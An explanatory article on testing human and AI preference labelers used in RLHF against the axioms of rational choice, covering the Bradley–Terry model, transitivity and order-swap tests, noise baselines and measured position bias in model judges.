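# Testing human and AI preference labelers with the axioms of rational choice

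## What preference labelers do and what consistency demands of them

In preference labeling, a labeler compares two or more responses from an AI system and records which one is better. Developers use these records to train chatbots and other AI systems and to compare systems with one another. The labeler may be a person, often a paid contractor, or a language model set up for the task (a model judge). Rational choice theory, the part of economics and philosophy that studies what makes choices coherent, lists conditions, or axioms, that these judgments must meet if they come from one stable ranking. For instance, the verdict should not depend on which response appeared first, and a labeler who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Researchers can check these conditions without knowing which response was really better, so the conditions are useful when there is no answer key.

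### From one label to a trained system

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. In poem A, a fish in a bowl keeps the ocean in her heart. In poem B, a fish with three seconds of memory finds every lap new. A labeler reads the request and both poems, and picks one. No program can mark the poems against a key, because neither is right or wrong the way an answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" is.

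In many labeling interfaces, labelers also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually discard this rating before training and keep only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Meta used the ratings in training Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

The developer then trains a reward model on many such records. A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that gives a single score to a prompt and response. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. The chatbot then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A labeler's choice of poem A therefore slightly affects how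 the chatbot writes poems that no labeler will ever see. Direct preference optimization, a popular and simpler alternative, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It still uses the same formula to link scores to labels, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows, so it makes the same assumptions about labelers.

### Who supplies the labels

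AI companies buy human labels from data vendors, who follow detailed written instructions and deliver the labels in weekly batches. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Some companies also collect labels by showing users two responses during ordinary use and asking which is better. Lambert estimates that a human label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a model judge costs less than a cent.

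A model judge gets much the same materials as a person: the prompt, the two responses and a set of instructions. An influential judge prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, tells the model not to let the order or length of the responses sway it, but whether the model complies has to be tested. The first documented large-scale use of model labels in training was Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model compares two responses using a principle from a written list.

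Model judges now do much of the evaluation, where there are too many responses for people to label. Their share of training labels is harder to establish because the mix behind the latest systems is not public. Academic studies find that model labels train systems about as well as human labels, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some pipelines send difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. In medicine, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists several clinical models that developers trained on judge scores. None of those projects reported a prospective comparison of judge labels with clinicians' labels on clinical measures independent of the judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising inside chatbot responses, uses human comparisons to define what counts as better. As a minimum, it checks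 whether model judges' verdicts stay the same after an order swap, in which the two responses exchange positions, and whether the judges agree with other judges more than they would by chance.

Replacing people with models saves money, but it also changes the source of the preferences in the reward model. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these preferences then come from the judge's own training, or from whoever wrote the list of principles, rather than from a sample of people.

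### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all of this training rests on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a labeler prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Only differences matter, since adding ten to every score changes no probability.

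Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the labels. If the reward model scores the chosen poem two points above the rejected one, that label adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it scores the chosen poem two points below, the label adds about 2.13, and training raises the chosen poem's score relative to the rejected one's.

The formula leaves out a great deal. It gives each response one number, although a labeler may care about accuracy, tone and length separately. It has no term for position, so P(A ≻ B) has to be the same whether A came first or second. It also has no term for who the labeler was or what they had labeled earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs among the model's assumptions, but Lambert notes that people's preferences may shift as they work through many examples in a row.

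The scores also tie the probabilities for different pairs together. Suppose a labeler prefers A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) gives three grades of stochastic transitivity, which is transitivity stated for choice probabilities:

- weak: P(A ≻ C) is at least one half;
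- moderate: P(A ≻ C) is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities;
- strong: P(A ≻ C) is at least the larger of the two.

Bradley–Terry implies the strong form and also fixes the exact probability that A beats C. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by one, so A and C differ by two and A must beat C 88% of the time. A labeler who picks A over C only 60% of the time satisfies the weak form but violates both the strong form and Bradley–Terry.

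When labelers choose from a menu (a set of options shown together) of three or more responses, the standard extension is the Plackett–Luce model, under which the odds between A and B don't depend on the number or quality of the other responses. The model gives A a chance of exp r(A) divided by the sum of exp r over everything on the menu. The chance of B has the same denominator, so the ratio of the two chances is exp(r(A) − r(B)).

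The Bradley–Terry model allows a labeler to give different answers to the same comparison. If two poems' scores differ by one point, the predicted chance that the lower-scoring poem wins is 27%. A single pair of contradictory labels is therefore not evidence against the model, although it contradicts a fixed ranking.

### Four families of axiom

The axioms below describe a labeler with a fixed ranking, and most also have a probabilistic version. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", and A ≻ B means "A is strictly better than B".

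**Order symmetry.** Let c(A, B) be the response a labeler picks when A comes first and B second. Order symmetry requires c(A, B) = c(B, A). In the probabilistic version, the chance of picking A is the same in both positions. A violation looks like this:

- Poem A first, poem B second: the labeler picks A.
- Poem B first, poem A second: the labeler picks B.

**Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The plainest violation is a cycle:

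- The labeler prefers A to B, and B to C.
- Asked about A and C, the labeler prefers C.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the classic defense of transitivity, the money pump. Someone with the cycle above who holds C will swap it for B, swap B for A, and then pay a little to swap A for C. They end up with C again, but with less money. Labelers do not trade poems, so they won't lose money this way, but the cycle is still a problem because no three numbers can satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

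Some philosophers deny that a cycle is always a mistake. Suppose a buyer prefers car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its beauty. Larry Temkin and others see no reason why these preferences should be transitive. John Broome replies that betterness is transitive by its meaning, and that if the comparison changes how a car strikes the buyer, the description of the option should include that change. Raheja and Pochhi also explain cycles in human preference data by different attributes dominating different comparisons. The dispute matters less for reward modeling. A standard reward model scores each response without seeing the one it is compared with, so it can't use Broome's richer description and can't learn a cycle, even one that may be reasonable.

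Besides transitivity, rational choice requires completeness, which means that for any two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Labeling interfaces tend to force labelers to satisfy it. Anthropic's early scale had eight points and no midpoint, so labelers could not mark two responses as tied or as not comparable. Interfaces can force transitivity too. OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses at once for its InstructGPT models, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs taken from a single ranking cannot form a cycle, so they are no evidence that the labeler would have avoided one if asked about each pair separately.

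**Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).** The relative preference between A and B should not depend on what else is on the menu. For probabilities, the ratio P(A | M) / P(B | M) is the same for every menu M that contains both. For definite choices the corresponding condition is that an option chosen from a large menu must still be among the choices from any smaller menu that contains it. A labeler breaks it as follows:

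- From poems A and B, the labeler picks A.
- From poems A, B and C, the labeler picks B.

**Revealed preference.** Here the labeler spends a budget instead of picking from a list. If someone buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁ when x₂ cost no more, the purchase reveals that x₁ is at least as good as x₂. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) then forbids x₁ from being strictly cheaper than x₂ on the occasion when the person bought x₂. In symbols, with p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p: if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, then p₂·x₁ ≥ p₂·x₂. The same holds when a chain of purchases links the two bundles. Suppose a labeler has five coins to spend on improving a response:

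- Accuracy costs 1 coin a unit and style costs 2: the labeler buys 1 unit of accuracy and 2 of style.
- Accuracy costs 2 and style costs 1: the labeler buys 2 units of accuracy and 1 of style.

The other bundle would have cost four coins each time, so each purchase implies that the labeler preferred the bundle they bought, and the two purchases contradict each other. GARP is weaker than the assumptions behind reward models. As Rawat notes, Bradley–Terry adds stochastic transitivity and a particular formula for the reward.

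### Rankings and scores

A representation theorem connects axioms like these to the existence of a score. The simplest one says that a preference over a finite set of options is complete and transitive if and only if there is a score u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

To prove this, we can score each response by the number of responses in the set that it is at least as good as, counting itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≻ A. Everything counted in A's score is then also counted in B's, and B's score also counts B itself, which A's does not, so B's score is strictly higher. Conversely, any preference that follows a numerical score is complete and transitive because the order on numbers is.

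A similar result holds for choices from menus. According to the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, one complete and transitive preference explains all of a person's choices exactly when they satisfy two conditions. The first is the menu condition given above under IIA. The second is that if a person would accept either of two options from a menu, adding options to that menu must leave both acceptable or neither. For choices under budgets, Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function explains the data exactly when the data satisfy GARP.

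These scores show only the order of the items, so scores of 1, 2, 3 and of 1, 2, 300 represent the same ranking of three poems. Reward models also need the distances between scores, which the Bradley–Terry model estimates from how often labelers prefer one item to the other. If every labeler picks A over B every time, the best-fitting gap between the scores of A and B is infinite.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that the "if and only if" in such theorems makes them valuable for testing AI systems. A system with a coherent objective satisfies the axioms. Conversely, a system that satisfies all of them on some body of data behaves as if it had a coherent objective, so no further test of the same data could show it to be irrational. The check compares a labeler's answers only with each other, so it needs no expert or correct verdict, and a researcher can generate thousands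 of questions. Andrews also acknowledges that the objective behind a perfectly coherent set of choices may be terrible.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, which developed in psychology and education, distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what the measurer meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

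Three imaginary labelers show what the axioms can and cannot detect. The first flips a coin, so its verdict changes on about half of the pairs when the same question is repeated. The second always picks the poem shown first, so it gives the same verdict when a question is repeated but reverses every verdict when the order is swapped. The third always picks the longer poem. It passes tests of repetition, order swaps, cycles and the addition of a third poem, because length ranks the poems consistently. Its flaw is visible only to someone who knows that the developer wanted good poems rather than long ones.

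The axioms therefore require more than repeatability but less than validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this gap for model judges with two rates. Invariance is how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it, and sensitivity is how often it changes after an edit that should. Neither rate bounds the other. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity. When the paper tested seven model judges on whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319.

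Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. If that is roughly right, comparing them on consistency alone will tend to make the models look better than they are, because noise causes violations of the axioms but a steady bias toward longer responses does not.

Labelers may also have no ranking to report on some questions. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested annotators of AI responses for choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. The annotators did not detect the swaps. An inconsistent label could therefore be an inaccurate record of a real preference or an opinion the labeler made up on the spot.

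### One labeler and many

Everything so far concerns the answers of a single labeler. Reward models, however, learn from the pooled labels of many, and the usual method treats those labelers as interchangeable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that when labelers really disagree, fitting a reward model is both statistical estimation and a way of settling their disagreements, much like a voting rule.

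Pooled preference data don't show whether labelers disagree with one another or individual labelers waver. Suppose six labelers out of ten prefer poem A and four prefer poem B, each with complete conviction. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of about 0.4, the same gap it would fit to one undecided labeler who picked A six times out of ten. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result showing that no number of pairwise labels can separate hidden types of labeler, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

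Voting theory adds axioms for the method that pools labelers' rankings, rather than for any individual's judgment. Pareto optimality requires that if every labeler ranks A above B, the pooled ranking does too. Pairwise majority consistency requires the pooled ranking to agree with the majority on every pair, whenever some feasible ranking can do so. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), a Bradley–Terry fit orders responses as a Borda count would, by how many rivals each response beats on average across voters. Rawat reproduces a proof that the same fit, with rewards restricted to weighted sums of a response's features, can violate both axioms even when every labeler has a flawless ranking. Majority preferences can also form a cycle when no individual's preferences do.

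A cycle or reversal in a pooled dataset therefore does not by itself show that any labeler was inconsistent. To test labelers, a researcher needs several related questions answered by the same person or model, and a record of who gave each answer. Without that record, the researcher can test only the pool as a whole. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends recording the source of each label wherever clinicians and model judges share the work.

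## Designing a test that separates inconsistency from noise

The axioms describe a labeler with one fixed ranking, but real labelers sometimes change their answer when they see the same question again. For people choosing between gambles, *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) puts the consistency of repeated choices at about 75–85% on average. So if a labeler reverses a verdict after the options swap order, the new order may have caused the reversal, or the labeler might have reversed it anyway. A test has to measure how often answers change when the question is simply repeated, and treat only the excess over that rate as a violation.

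### How much inconsistency chance produces

Suppose a labeler has no order bias and picks poem A over poem B 60% of the time, with each answer independent of the others. If the labeler is asked twice, the verdict changes when they pick A then B (0.6 × 0.4 = 24%) or B then A (another 24%), for a total of 48%. In general, if the chance of picking A is p, the verdict changes with probability 2p(1 − p), which falls to 18% at p = 0.9. A researcher who asked once in each order would see reversals on nearly half of the 60% pairs, even though order had no effect.

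Cycles arise by chance in the same way. Take a labeler who obeys the Bradley–Terry model exactly, beating B with A 60% of the time and C with B 60% of the time. Under the model the odds multiply. Each step has odds of 1.5 to 1, so A beats C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles:

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308 = 11.1%
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.692 = 11.1%

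Together they make up about 22% of triples. A labeler who flips a coin for every answer produces cycles in 25%.

| Chance that A beats B, and B beats C | Verdict changes between two askings | A beats C | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 48% | 69% | 22% |
| 70% | 42% | 84% | 15% |
| 80% | 32% | 94% | 8% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% | 2% |

A cycle rate of 20% could therefore come from a labeler with consistent underlying preferences if the comparisons are hard, but the same rate on easy comparisons would be strong evidence against Bradley–Terry. Under Bradley–Terry, the two directions of a cycle are also equally likely whatever the scores, so if a labeler's cycles on one triple nearly all run the same way over many repetitions, Bradley–Terry noise cannot explain them.

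### Comparing swaps with repeats

The repeat rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the labeler gets the identical question again. It is the baseline for other tests. Let p₁ be the chance of picking A when A comes first, and p₂ the chance when A comes second. After an order swap, the verdict changes with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Subtracting the average repeat rate for the two orders leaves exactly (p₁ − p₂)².

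Moderate biases are hard to see because the excess of swap changes over repeat changes is the square of the difference between p₁ and p₂, the probabilities of picking A when it comes first and second. If a labeler picks A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, swapping the order changes 50% of verdicts and plain repetition changes 46%. The excess is only four percentage points, although order shifts the choice by 20. On pairs like these, it is better to ask many times in each order and compare p₁ with p₂ directly. Comparing how often repetition changes the verdict in each order can miss the bias, because a labeler who always picks the first response has a rate of zero in both.

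Inconsistency is much easier to separate from noise when a labeler has little noise. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV judged which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates, or more uncertainty about the US debt ceiling. When the researchers resent 493 requests unchanged, JEV picked a different winner in 1.4% of cases. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in about 9%. Noise of the size they measured can't account for most of those reversals.

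Some studies save effort by testing for order effects and noise together. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators re-rate some pairs of responses after a long delay, with the order reversed. Every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale, so combining the tests did little harm. If the ratings had changed more, the researchers could not have told whether order or noise was responsible.

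### Asking people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of whether people repeat their preferences between chatbot responses to their own past queries. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same stored pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the first preference was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better".

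Independent draws would give an agreement of 68% if people picked their usual favorite 80% of the time. But the sample is small, so the 95% margin of error on the overall figure is about 11 points either way, even without adjusting for several answers coming from the same person. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The scale also had a middle option, "about the same", so a move from a slight preference to a tie counts as a change of side. Someone answering at random on this five-point scale would return to the same side only 40% of the time, so the 58.6% is further from random answering than it looks. The researchers nevertheless dropped the slight preferences and tested their reward models on the "much better" pairs only.

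The time between repeated questions also matters, because if it is too short, people may remember their answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people chose between snacks and saw some pairs twice in one session. Across 1,726 repeated pairs, they were more likely to make the same choice when the two presentations were closer together. The study concludes that preferences drift even within a session, although memory could produce some of the same pattern. Drift does not explain all the variation, since *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people varied their answers even when they faced the same problem several times in a row.

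Drift and momentary error call for different baselines. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of trials, so that any change inside the block is error, while true preferences may differ from one block to the next. Suppose a labeler picks A 90% of the time in one session and 30% of the time in another:

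- Repeats within a session change the verdict in 18% and 42% of cases, or 30% on average.
- Repeats across the two sessions change it in 66%.
- The labeler picks A 60% of the time overall, so a researcher who assumed independent draws would expect 48%.

Repeating some questions within a session and others across sessions reveals this difference. The formula for order swaps applies here too, giving 66% − 30% = (0.9 − 0.3)². Where possible, axiom tests should compare answers to related questions from the same session, because a cycle built from answers given on different days may only show that the labeler changed their mind.

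Researchers disagree about how far independence fails in practice. Birnbaum argued against the assumption, made in standard tests of transitivity, that one person's repeated choices are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that Birnbaum's own tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates and that the results did not replicate within participants.

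### Asking model judges again

Researchers can ask a model judge the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers. They can also control one source of noise, the temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each next word. At temperature 0, it should always pick the most likely word and give identical answers to identical questions.

Setting the temperature to 0 often doesn't make an AI judge's answers fully repeatable. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges from Google and Anthropic ten times each at temperature 0, with the model version and the order of responses fixed. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared chatbot responses with a reference response. Any two runs disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark and 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Across judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude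 Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these judges, so the individual figures are less informative than the spread, which shows that a noise baseline measured on one judge can't be used for another.

The noise is also uneven across comparisons, which the averages don't show. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, about 40% of run pairs disagreed, close to the rate for a labeler who picks A 70% of the time. A researcher who subtracted a flat 5% from every comparison would correct far too little on the unstable ones and too much on the rest.

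Ayyagari suspects that the changes come from rounding differences when cloud servers process many requests together, but did not isolate the cause. The measured rates are lower bounds, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the model again. Adding a meaningless random string to each prompt prevents this. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses ten repeats at temperature 0, ten more with random strings, and a separate order swap. It reports changes of 2–9% for leading judges on the repetition tests.

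Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of responses, 50 times per pair, at the default temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their pair. At temperature 0, the figure dropped to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the responses varied at random between trials, so these figures mix noise with order bias.

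They also measure the share of verdicts outside the majority, while Ayyagari's figures measure the share of run pairs that disagree. For a judge that picks A 60% of the time and B otherwise, the first measure is 40% and the second is 48%. If the judges had answered only A or B, the 13.6% could correspond to as much as 23.5% by Ayyagari's measure. Studies use the term "flip rate" for both measures and for the effect of order swaps, so flip rates are comparable only when their definitions match.

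The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes are probably noise, since each majority was based on 20 answers and some pairs were close. Even so, a researcher should keep the prompt and temperature fixed throughout a test and treat a change to either as a new labeler. The temperature should be the one at which the judge will produce labels, because results at temperature 0 are a poor guide to the noise in labels collected at temperature 1.

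The answer format can also distort a test by losing verdicts. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict, mostly because they hit the length limit before giving one. Requiring a structured reply with a verdict field almost eliminated the problem.

Repeating a question can be unnecessary if the model's provider reveals the probability of each answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and told them to answer "1" or "2". They read the probability the model gave to each number, which yields an estimate of p from a single request. But the model must answer before writing any reasoning. A judge that reasons first may reach a different verdict, so repetition is safer for such judges.

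### Choosing pairs and the number of repeats

A test needs both close pairs, whose responses are nearly equal in quality, and far pairs, whose responses clearly differ. Almost any labeler with a ranking will pass a test made only of far pairs, while a test made only of close pairs makes it hard to tell an orderly labeler from a random one. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 22% cycle rate from the coin-flip rate of 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs roughly 1,800 unrelated triples. If the labeler prefers the higher-ranked of two neighboring responses 90% of the time, the cycle rate is 2% and about 20 triples are enough.

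The researcher should use separate evidence, such as quality scores from other labelers, to decide which pairs are close in quality. Yagubyan instead called questions "easy" if their rate of minority verdicts was below 10% and "hard" otherwise. The rate averaged 2.9% for easy questions and 23.6% for hard ones, but this difference follows largely from the definition and does not show that close quality caused the noise.

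Every result also needs a comparison with a random labeler, whose score depends heavily on the number of options. With three options there are eight possible sets of answers, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that are transitive, so a labeler that answers at random passes 75% of the time. With seven options there are 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible sets of answers. Wasson and colleagues calculate that only 5,040 of these, or 0.24%, are transitive. Passing the larger test is much stronger evidence of transitivity, but failing it proves less because one noisy answer on a close pair can create a cycle. The comparison should therefore also include a simulated labeler that obeys the axiom but has the measured amount of noise. If it scores about the same as the random labeler, the test can't detect inconsistency at that noise level.

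The number of repeats depends on how small a preference the researcher wants to detect. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, participants saw all ten pairings of five items 15 times each, somewhat fewer than the common rule of thumb of 20. As the title indicates, people's answers can vary a great deal without violating transitivity. If a pair is presented 50 times, as Yagubyan did, one response must win at least 33 times to differ significantly from chance. Reliably detecting a true 60% preference takes about 200 presentations, which is feasible for a model but hardly for a person. With people, it is more practical to repeat many pairs once each and estimate how often, on average, they make the same choice again.

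Taking the majority of several answers reduces noise, but slowly on close pairs. If a labeler picks one option 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers favors that option only 75% of the time. Taking the majority also does not correct order bias.

### Allowing ties

If two responses seem equally good, a labeler without a tie option has to pick one, perhaps at random, and the repeat rate on that pair approaches 50%. In Yagubyan's study, both judges scored the two sets of responses almost equally on a ten-point scale, yet they often named a winner when comparing them. A tie option lets the labeler report indifference.

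Allowing ties also creates new ways to disagree. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers with ties allowed, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a decisive verdict. Repeat tests have the same problem. Ayyagari counts a move from a win to a tie the same as a reversal. Reporting reversals separately from moves to or from a tie avoids treating a small shift in the threshold for calling a tie as a change in preference.

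Allowing a tie as a third answer also changes the random baseline. On one of Yagubyan's questions, 56% of verdicts differed from the most common one, which the paper describes as worse than a fair coin. With only two possible answers, that figure could never exceed 50%. It would be about 67% for a labeler picking evenly among A, B and a tie, so this judge did somewhat better than chance.

Transitivity can also fail when labelers report ties. A labeler may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. This pattern violates the strict axiom, but it is much milder than a cycle of firm preferences. Researchers should decide before the test whether to count it as a violation.

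### Keeping each labeler's answers separate

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no single labeler's preferences do, and averaging one labeler's answers can also create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example with three options. In one set of choices, the labeler picks x over y 90% of the time, y over z 60% and x over z 90%, which fits the ranking x, y, z. In another set, the percentages are 20%, 90% and 0%, which fits y, z, x. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so the labeler appears to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, a cycle that neither set contains.

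In their data, averaging hid inconsistency instead. The researchers tested whether each model's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on all 12 sets of questions, which covered six levels of severity in two presentation orders, but it passed when the 12 sets were averaged. Averaging over people, prompts or presentation orders can hide inconsistency in the same way, so the test should be run before any averaging.

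With human labelers, researchers need to know who gave each label and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the labelers. They propose, without presenting data, that stress or prolonged exposure to distressing material could change a labeler's judgments over time. If many labelers work under the same conditions, their judgments could change in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not average out the effect. Testing this hypothesis would require asking each labeler the same questions at different points in a work shift and comparing their answers only with their own.

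## Swapping the order of two responses

An order-swap test needs only two questions per pair, one for each order. If one response is better, a labeler who picks a different response after the swap was wrong in one of the two orders.

### Running the test

1. Choose close pairs and far pairs, and fix the prompt and the temperature.
2. Ask the labeler to compare A and B with A in the first slot.
3. Ask again with B in the first slot and change nothing else. A model judge should get each question in a fresh conversation. People should answer other questions in between, and half of them should start with B first.
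4. Translate the answers from slots into responses. A labeler who answers "the first one" both times has picked A once and B once.
5. Sort the pairs by outcome: the same response won twice, the first slot won twice, the second slot won twice, the labeler called a tie in one order only, or the labeler called a tie in both.
6. Ask some questions again without a swap to get the repeat rate.

### Separating content from position

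Suppose a judge picks response A 80% of the time when A is first and 40% of the time when A is second. The average, 60%, is the content preference. The position effect is half the difference, so A gains 20 percentage points from coming first and loses 20 from coming second. A researcher who showed only the order with A first would see 80% and could not tell this judge from one that picks A 80% of the time in either order.

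Percentages have a ceiling, so a response that already wins 95% of the time on content cannot gain another 20 points. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no ceiling, and they are also the scale on which the Bradley–Terry model measures score differences. The model needs only one extra term:

- A first: log-odds of picking A = content + position
- A second: log-odds of picking A = content − position

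For the judge above, the log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Half their sum gives a content preference of 0.49, and half their difference gives a position effect of 0.90. The content preference converts back to 62%, slightly more than the simple average.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two orders together identify both terms, even when the judge can call a tie, while a single order identifies only their sum. The proof applies to probabilities, but most judges return only a verdict, so a researcher has to estimate the position effect from many swapped pairs.

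The log-odds version also explains why the same judge can look badly biased on one set of pairs and nearly unbiased on another. If responses A and B are equally good, a judge with a position effect of 0.90 picks A 71% of the time when A is first and 29% when A is second. If A is far better, with a content preference of 3, the same judge picks A 98% of the time when A is first and 89% when A is second.

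### Three measures and what they miss

Researchers report the result of a swap test in three main ways. When the labeler must pick a winner, all three depend on F, the share of pairs on which the first slot wins both times, and S, the share on which the second slot does.

- The flip rate is F + S.
- The share of first-slot wins, counted over all verdicts, is 50% + (F − S)/2.
- The share of pairs decided by position is F + S again, under a name that blames position for every flip.

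If the judge in the example answers independently each time, the first slot wins twice on 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6) and the second slot on 8% (0.2 × 0.4). The flip rate is therefore 56%, and the first-slot share is 70%. But the judge would also change 40% of its verdicts if it saw the pairs again in the same order, so it is misleading to say that position decided 56% of the pairs.

The first-slot share has the opposite weakness, because F and S cancel. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders on half the pairs, and the second slot in both orders on the other half, has a first-slot share of 50% and a flip rate of 100%.

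Real judges show a milder version of this. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four models wrote the summaries, all kept to about a tenth of the article's length so that the judges could not simply favor the longer one. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. The researchers ran the test twice, first with the article before the summaries and then with it after them. The last column below follows from the two before it.

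| Judge | Place of the article | First slot won twice | Second slot won twice | Flip rate | First-slot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
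| GPT-5-mini | after | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

In the last row, GPT-OSS-120b picks the first slot almost exactly half the time, yet it changes its verdict on nearly a quarter of the pairs when the responses are swapped. Some of these reversals are noise, since it also changed 14.9% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated identical questions for 50 of the articles. Repetition can't explain the remaining roughly nine points, so order must have pushed this judge toward the first slot on some pairs and toward the second on others. GPT-4o-mini changed only 1.6% of its verdicts on repetition, so nearly all of its 45.9% flip rate comes from order.

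### Which slot model judges favor

The favored slot also depends on the layout of the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favored the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. In seven of the table's eight rows, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A finding that a judge favors the first response may therefore hold only for the prompt used in the test.

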